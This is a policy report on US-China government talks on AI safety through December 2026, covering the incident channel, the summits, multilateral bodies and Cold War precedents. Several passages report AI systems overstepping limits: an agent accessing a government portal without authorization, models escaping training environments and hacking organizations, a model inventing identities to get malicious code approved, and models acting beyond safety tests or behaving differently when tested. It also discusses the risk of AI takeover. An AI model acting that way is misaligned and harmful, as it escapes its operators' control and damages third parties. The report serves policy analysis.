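# US-China talks on AI standards, and whether China would leave multilateral AI safety efforts

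## What the two governments have agreed so far

The governments of the United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have talked about its dangers since 2023, with long gaps. In September 2026 they set up an official US-China AI dialogue and agreed to create an incident channel, a direct line for either government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. They have gone no further on paper, and as of 5 December 2026 they have no common safety standard, no joint way of monitoring misuse of AI, and no means of checking on each other. It is unclear whether they could agree on these measures, or whether China would stay in multilateral AI safety efforts.

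American documents call the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including chatbots. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than any human, so the American texts are easy to misread.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it on very large collections of text, code and images, and the same model can then write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer for a user. Because the set of frontier models keeps changing, lawmakers who need a fixed threshold usually base it on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI is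 10²⁶. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. Many of the Chinese ones are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and no one can recall the published copies.

Governments worry both about misuse, in which people use AI to do harm such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons work, and about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. Events in 2026 made loss of control a practical concern for diplomats. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June, and an Anthropic model that made up identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Either case would count as loss of control only if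 the operators could not have stepped in promptly. Two governments would have to settle questions like this before they could warn each other of "incidents".

A safety standard is a written requirement or test that a developer or a model must meet. Some standards cover how a company works, such as whether it keeps records and reports accidents. Others cover the model itself. For example, a standard might require a developer to test whether a model gives a novice useful help in making a pathogen, and forbid its release if it scores above a set limit. Standards can be voluntary, like ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organizations manage AI, or binding, like China's 2025 national standard on labelling AI-generated content. To share a standard in any useful sense, two countries would have to agree on the wording, run the tests in the same way and accept each other's results. They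 would probably also want verification, meaning ways for each to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

The record below covers only official talks between the two governments, because only these can commit Washington or Beijing. Track II talks bring together scholars, former officials and company staff, who can float ideas that a serving official could not safely raise and can go on meeting when relations are bad. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has suggested that keeping channels of communication open may itself reduce risk. Some meetings fall between official and Track II talks. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one in Beijing on 25 August 2026, the third in a series that began in 2023, where officials from Chinese agencies and local authorities discussed AI and other topics with think-tank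 staff and American participants including the Asia Society.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Delegations first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, for one day, and issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts of the meeting, the United States complained about misuse of AI by China, and China complained about US technology restrictions.

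The two governments chose different kinds of officials to lead the talks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the American leads were the senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese lead was the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, a regional desk. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science ministry, economic planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry took part in a supporting role. Geopolitechs infers from the staffing that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to support the overall relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialized channel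 for managing technological risk. This is an outside analyst's inference, but China's choice of a regional desk as lead fits it well.

A second round of talks on AI seemed likely after Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's top diplomat Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. The Chinese press release pointed to another session, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time, but that session never took place under Biden.

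Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Before the 2026 dialogue began, Asia Society called it the only concrete bilateral understanding on AI up to then. The leaders did not define human control or provide a way to check on it. The statement also does not cover any other military use of AI, such as choosing targets or steering drones.

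The channel then lapsed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how Washington had staffed it, since neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post survived the change of administration in January 2025. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable, given how fast the technology was advancing, that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject.

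### From Beijing to Washington, May–September 2026

President Donald Trump revived the idea on a visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Guo gave no date or agenda.

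Contacts between the two governments over the summer were informal. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had exchanges on AI, described as "limited", with Chinese counterparts at a G20 finance meeting. Both countries also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, a G20 text.

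The two governments held the first official session of their new AI dialogue during a trade negotiation. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit, and called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during this eighth round of trade consultations, under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats had already met in Geneva two years earlier, so the ministry presumably called this dialogue the first because it was the first under that mechanism. The ministry did not disclose what the delegates discussed.

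The AI talks had therefore moved from the diplomats and security staff of 2024 to the officials who handle tariffs. This helps because Bessent and He are more senior than anyone who went to Geneva, meet often, and have direct access to their presidents. But a breakdown over tariffs could also end the AI talks.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Shortly before the visit, both governments had been wary of limits on AI. Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, ChinaTechNews.com reports. Chinese officials and state-backed media had dismissed an American executive's warnings as scaremongering meant to help the United States. At the summit, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent misuse. Trump agreed to the dialogue and the channel but remained reluctant to add guardrails because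 he wanted to preserve America's lead.

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, lists other agreements from the summit: a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, further work on reducing tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, and a two-month extension of the trade truce. The military memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel, though a serious AI incident involving armed forces might concern both. Analysts told the Associated Press that the summit had brought no major breakthrough but that the working-level arrangements were worth having.

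### The two texts of September 2026

The White House released its statement, the *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese State Council posted its own on its English-language site on Saturday 26 September. The passages on AI are short, and ChinaTechNews.com quotes both in full.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" the US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of" the China-US AI Dialogue |
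| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of SI | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents |

The wording is close enough to suggest that officials agreed on it beforehand. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from the same day, matches the Chinese version on every point.

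The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This small difference doesn't affect the substance, but it is notable because Washington announced an agreement that does not appear in Beijing's version, and the same thing happened two months later on a more important matter. The two versions also differ slightly on timing. The Chinese wording commits the two sides to a session "in" November, while the American wording, "by" November, would also allow an earlier one.

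The commitments are modest. Both texts commit the governments to exchange views, meet again on a rough date, and set up a channel. Neither passage sets a deadline for opening the channel, names a responsible agency on either side, or mentions safety standards, model testing, verification, open-weight models or military uses. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The phrase "risks and benefits" would also allow a session spent largely on benefits.

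Some of what the texts omit later appeared as hopes for the November session. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), which drew on conversations with people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. One of them said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article sets out three directions for the talks. First, the two sides would work out how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behavior amounts to serious loss of control. Second, they would settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a party fails to report. Third, they would place AI within wider exchanges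 in which China participates fully and more countries are heard.

Bessent gave an American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either government has publicly come to the subject of safety standards, but officials can exchange testing practices without either country having to adopt the other's tests.

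The Chinese and American lists overlap on incident alerts, but neither is an agreed agenda. Only the Chinese list includes grading risks, and only the American one includes testing before release. The two subjects are related because testers need some idea of which results are dangerous.

### Shenzhen and the question of military decisions

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting lasted about an hour. It came three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. No joint text on AI followed, and the three accounts of what the leaders agreed do not match.

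Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), an article on a news aggregation site. He added that "we didn't get into the definition," and on the same day he spoke against strong regulation of AI. His tone has changed from his reluctance in September, but officials have little to work on because neither leader has defined the guardrails.

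China's official account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which is on the State Council's website. In it, Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination to address AI safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control." The account presents this as Xi's own proposal, includes no reply to it from Trump, and does not mention guardrails.

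Bessent gave the third account the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved at all times in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let the technology act autonomously in major military actions. He listed this among the main achievements of the trip and insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

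The Chinese account does not confirm this. It does not mention military decisions, and its phrase "under human control" could apply equally to a chatbot or a power grid. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since the two statements are compatible and Beijing had already accepted in Lima the narrower point about nuclear weapons. But both governments reported the Lima understanding, while the only evidence for this one is a single American official's statement. Its scope is also uncertain, because Bessent spoke first of "any" military decisions and then of "major" military actions and operations. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first rule but might not break the second.

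Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen that day, after meeting him. The declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention AI, though it would have been a natural place to restate the Lima principle and extend it to Russia. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the three set no timetable for the nuclear dialogue and that Putin said the statement would not force any country to comply.

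### The session due in November, and Miami

Both September texts included a promise to hold another session of the AI dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the next session as set for November. This is weak evidence that the session had not yet happened, because the line appears in a photo caption and may only repeat the September announcement.

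By 5 December, no readout of a November session had surfaced from either government, and nobody had been named as leading one. Officials may have met quietly, as they did in September, when the Chinese Commerce Ministry mentioned the AI talks only some days afterwards. They may have treated the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Or the session may have been delayed. A delay of some weeks would mean little in itself, but the second round that Beijing announced in August 2024 was also delayed, and the channel then went unused for two years.

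Trump and Xi next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne reports that the Shenzhen meeting left two issues unresolved, the final form of the tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Its report mentions no plan to discuss AI. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), a discussion that the National Committee on US-China Relations recorded on 23 November, also mentions a December meeting but lists no AI item for it. The two presidents could still discuss AI there, as they did in Shenzhen.

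### The multilateral bodies

Beijing does not regard the bilateral dialogue as the main place for making rules. On 28 September, two days after the State Council published its text, Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking with the United States through the AI dialogue. In the same answer, he called for a fair system of global AI governance with the United Nations in a central role, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The UN is one of several forums where many states work together on AI safety.

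| Body or process | What it does |
|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Forty experts assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and other participants discuss how to govern AI |
| AI summits | Leaders and ministers issue declarations, in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies compare ways of evaluating advanced models |
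| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts review the science on the risks of general-purpose AI |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies write voluntary technical standards for AI |
| International Telecommunication Union | This UN agency writes technical standards for communications, including some for AI |
| G20 | Large economies agree on broad principles |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | An intergovernmental body, proposed by China in July 2025, for cooperation on AI development and governance |

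A state can withdraw from international AI safety efforts by formally leaving a body, which requires a public announcement. It can also withdraw without announcing its departure, by suspending talks, refusing to sign a text, attending without contributing anything of substance, or moving its effort to a rival forum.

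## The case for small agreements between rivals

Some American officials and scholars think the modest texts of September 2026 are about right in scope. They expect the United States and China to keep competing over AI and doubt that either will accept limits on its own developers. But they think the two can agree on narrow, practical matters, such as warning each other of accidents and comparing ways of testing models. Gewirtz and Sheehan write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down but they still have plenty to talk about." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a version of this view. So do some former US diplomats, analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology and the German Marshall Fund (two American research organizations), and several experts who discussed the dialogue at the Brookings Institution, a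 Washington think tank, in October 2026.

### Bessent's statement of policy

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent presented the AI dialogue as part of a wider policy "to de-risk, not to decouple," alongside new boards for trade and investment. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to set up the incident channel, compare ways of testing models, and exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. None of this would oblige an American company to change anything. Bessent also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences and said their interests would not always coincide.

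In May he had given a different reason for the talks. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading the race, and he planned to build "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the work and then spread them to the world. On that reasoning the talks depend on the American lead, which is shrinking. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. If the two countries are instead talking because they face the same dangers, a smaller gap makes the talks more urgent, because more models in more hands could do serious harm.

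Chinese state media reported the speech selectively. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) repeated Bessent's general purpose for the dialogue but left out the testing of models, the incident channel and the warning about illusions. The omissions may mean little in a short report on a gala dinner, but nothing in the report indicates that Beijing has accepted testing before release as a subject for the talks.

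### Harms that cross borders

The case for small agreements starts from the claim that some harms would hit both countries. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, gives cybersecurity as an example. It says that American frontier models had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same, and that people could misuse either country's models against targets anywhere. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) also found experts who saw room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and mistrust.

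Developers in both countries have also had accidents. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Dylan Welch writes that OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organizations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of safety tests.

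Neither country can prevent such harms alone, because its laws do not reach laboratories in the other. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, makes this argument in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Xiao names cyber operations, biological research, autonomous weapons and large-scale disinformation as areas where instability in one country can quickly spread to others.

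The claim is stronger for some of these harms than for others. A pathogen or a self-spreading computer program could cross any border and reach a country that had no say over the model that helped make it. A government can do a good deal by itself against fraud or ordinary hacking, for instance by making its banks fix their software. Shared danger also doesn't guarantee cooperation. A warning mostly benefits the country that receives it and embarrasses the one that sends it. Each government has to expect that it will sometimes need the warning itself.

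### What small agreements would cost

Supporters of small agreements say such deals would give away few secrets. At the Brookings event, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing," in which the two sides would begin by exchanging limited information about worrying incidents, including some already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges that would not require binding limits on either side. Possible subjects include how to test models that may behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build sealed testing environments, called sandboxes, that models cannot escape. Engineers can discuss these methods without handing over a model, though the discussions may still reveal something about what a model can do.

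*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, extends the argument to the armed forces, arguing that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on military innovation.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at Brookings that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He explained that the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need for such a treaty. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic subjects.

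Some former officials also see the talks as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, spoke at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported Chu's view that talking shows Washington where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. Chu called this "self-preservation from a national security standpoint" and added that without it Washington could not understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade Americans who distrust the talks, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to send delegates who reveal very little.

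### Accidents that look like attacks

The last step in the argument concerns mistakes in a crisis. Xiao Qian warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese defenders would see a skilled intrusion coming from American servers. If Washington called quickly to explain, they could check the explanation against the evidence on their own machines instead of having to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

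A message calling an attack an accident proves little, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The message is more believable if it comes from officials whose earlier messages turned out to be true, which is the main reason to meet regularly before anything goes wrong. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking."

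Nuclear diplomacy offers some support. Governments sometimes notify each other before they launch a missile, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found that modest, clearly defined agreements of this kind between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems often failed because the parties lacked shared security interests. Because missile tests are planned, the comparison holds better for planned AI events, such as a large test of a model's hacking abilities, than for accidents, which nobody can announce beforehand.

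### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

A closer precedent comes from the Cold War at sea. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, aircraft passed dangerously close, and both sides made threatening movements. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972. According to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, it required the two navies to:

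- take steps to avoid collisions, and stay out of each other's formations;
- keep surveillance ships at a safe distance from the ships they were watching;
- use accepted international signals when maneuvering close to each other;
- refrain from simulated attacks, from launching objects toward the other side's ships and from shining lights on their bridges;
- give three to five days' notice, as a rule, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft.

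The navies also had to exchange information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and meet every year to review the agreement. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons.

The negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving out difficult subjects. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the US Navy would accept only general rules of conduct. The historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says the agreement was possible only because Moscow gave way after being promised that the two sides could return to the question. Washington also insisted on leaving out rules for submarines operating against other submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry.

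Both navies had reason to keep to the agreement. Their ships operated close together and, as the Naval History and Heritage Command notes, both recognized that an unexpected clash could lead to a world war. Naval officers also managed the agreement themselves, which the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers one reason it succeeded. These officers knew the work, and some of them might later have to apply the rules at sea.

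The officers kept their reviews out of the news. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the naval historian David Winkler describes a document stamp that read "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY." An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish the pilot. The admiral would probably not have said this in public.

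The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan seriously tested the agreement. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeated violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets could then claim Washington had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish social events, and their Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

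Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the reviews had led the Soviets to stop certain kinds of harassment and the Americans to change how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Two years later he said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. These are the judgments of an official responsible for the agreement, and better relations in the 1970s may account for part of the decline.

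There is firmer evidence that the meetings lasted. Washington delayed the 1985 review by six months after an American officer was killed in East Germany, but then held it. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records a review in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea. By then Russian jets had made several low passes over American warships in the Baltic and Black seas. The agreement has therefore been more reliable as a way to handle complaints than as a guarantee of good conduct.

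A review of Winkler's book published by Air University concludes that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it. The case for small AI agreements depends on this claim, but AI accidents differ from naval incidents in four ways. The harassment at sea was mostly deliberate, so an admiral could order it to stop, while nobody orders an AI agent to escape. Crews could also see what the other side was doing, whereas the company that caused an AI accident may be the only one that knows about it. Both navies were under central state command, but private companies build most frontier models and anyone can run an open-weight one. Finally, a complaint about a dangerous flight revealed nothing about the aircraft's design, while a useful report of an AI accident might reveal what the model can do.

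China's record with such agreements is less encouraging. The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998 and a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014, both using many ideas from the 1972 agreement, but dangerous encounters continued. Winkler gives several reasons. The two countries disagree about what foreign forces may do in waters near China, they now publicize each other's bad behavior, and the agreements were between defense ministries, so the Chinese leadership felt free to break off contact. Both presidents directly back the AI dialogue, but that addresses only the last of these problems. Beijing has also left hotline calls unanswered in past crises, as *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts.

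In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren still recommend the 1998 agreement as a model. They argue that US-China dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. They also propose a joint review after each incident, much like the navies' annual meetings.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* makes a separate criticism. It argues that the 1972 agreement raised the Soviet Navy's prestige, and that a Chinese version would suggest that China's navy was the equal of the American one. Status matters less for AI, because the gap between the two countries' models is already small and their presidents have announced a dialogue.

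### What unofficial talks have produced

Scholars and former officials tried the small-agreements approach in Track II talks before governments took it up. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have convened talks on AI and national security since October 2019. The teams met in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Tsinghua CISS counts 14 rounds by June 2026, along with project reports and three reports on AI terminology. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* introduces a further publication by members of both delegations.

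The work on terms could help officials settle what counts as an "incident." Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua CISS, suggests using Track II talks to work out whether the rule on human control of nuclear weapons could extend to other strategic weapons. In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded after seven years of the talks, Hass and Edelman discuss the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats.

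A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, such as bans on copying or improving themselves without human approval and on helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for international agreements on emergency preparedness, including incident reporting. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

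The evidence that governments adopted any of these ideas is circumstantial. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons after five years of Track II talks on AI and security, and the incident channel of 2026 resembles part of the Venice proposal. In June 2026 Sun proposed that the two countries work on classifying and grading AI risks, and that subject was listed first in the Chinese agenda that Yuyuan Tantian published in October. But officials may have arrived at these ideas without the scholars' help. Hotlines date from the Cold War, and many regulators grade risks, as the EU does in its AI Act.

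People who favor Track II talks generally don't think they are enough. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, writes in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that they are valuable but no substitute for direct talks between governments. Chan made a similar point at Brookings, saying that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top."

### The objection that talk achieves nothing

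Critics can point to the Geneva talks of 2024, which produced no results, and to the texts of September 2026, which require nothing of any developer. Even Welch, who favors the talks, writes that recent US-China engagement has produced little but frustration. CNAS notes that the single understanding on nuclear weapons took "a year of grinding diplomacy."

One reply to critics is that they expect the wrong thing from the talks. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the purpose is to lay the groundwork for a common understanding, not to negotiate specific outcomes. That goal makes failure hard to detect, because two governments can work toward a common understanding for years without changing anything.

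Sheehan's case for technical exchanges is more convincing. A company that learns how to build a more secure sandbox has its own reasons to use it, so an exchange can make models safer even if neither government makes a promise or trusts the other. But the exchange depends on both sides sending people who know the work and can speak about it.

Others defend talks as a first step. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests a working group that starts with information sharing that requires little of either side, then "ratchets up" into substantive technical and political cooperation. Chan also wants to start piecemeal and build from there. But that progression worries some other supporters of the talks. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes crisis channels because they would not constrain American AI. It warns against any drift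 toward enforceable limits, noting that the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the convention banning biological weapons also began with talks.

The 1972 agreement does not settle this dispute. Though small, it included rules that a captain could break and a yearly meeting where the other navy could complain, so it is better evidence for small agreements than for talks that produce none. The AI dialogue has no comparable rules so far. For the November session, Chan and Sheehan hoped for two results that Chan considered feasible: a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border AI incidents. By 5 December, neither government had announced either one.

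## The case for a binding agreement that can be checked

Supporters of binding limits don't object to an incident channel. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists AI hotlines between the two governments among the steps they could take now. But a warning helps only if somebody can still repair the damage, and MIRI's researchers think a sufficiently capable AI could permanently take control from humans.

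That belief underlies the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and that no government would accept that risk from a nuclear power plant. The 10 percent figure summarizes opinions, which vary widely among experts. MIRI also thinks one country could achieve little by stopping alone. It estimated in 2025 that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and the gap has narrowed since. Either government would therefore want proof that the other had stopped too.

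A binding agreement could require less than a halt. In one example from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), developers would have to test whether a frontier model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. Inspectors would face much the same problem under either rule, because they would have to find out which models a developer had built, and with what data and code.

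### Three proposals

| Proposal | Whom it addresses | Limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody by name, though only governments can enforce a prohibition | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Governments, led by the United States and China | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | An international body and the two countries' own intelligence services |
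| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November 2026 | AI companies | Evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Not specified |

The Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, organized the statement, which Bloomberg reported on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). So many people with such different politics could sign partly because the statement is one sentence long and doesn't specify how a ban would work.

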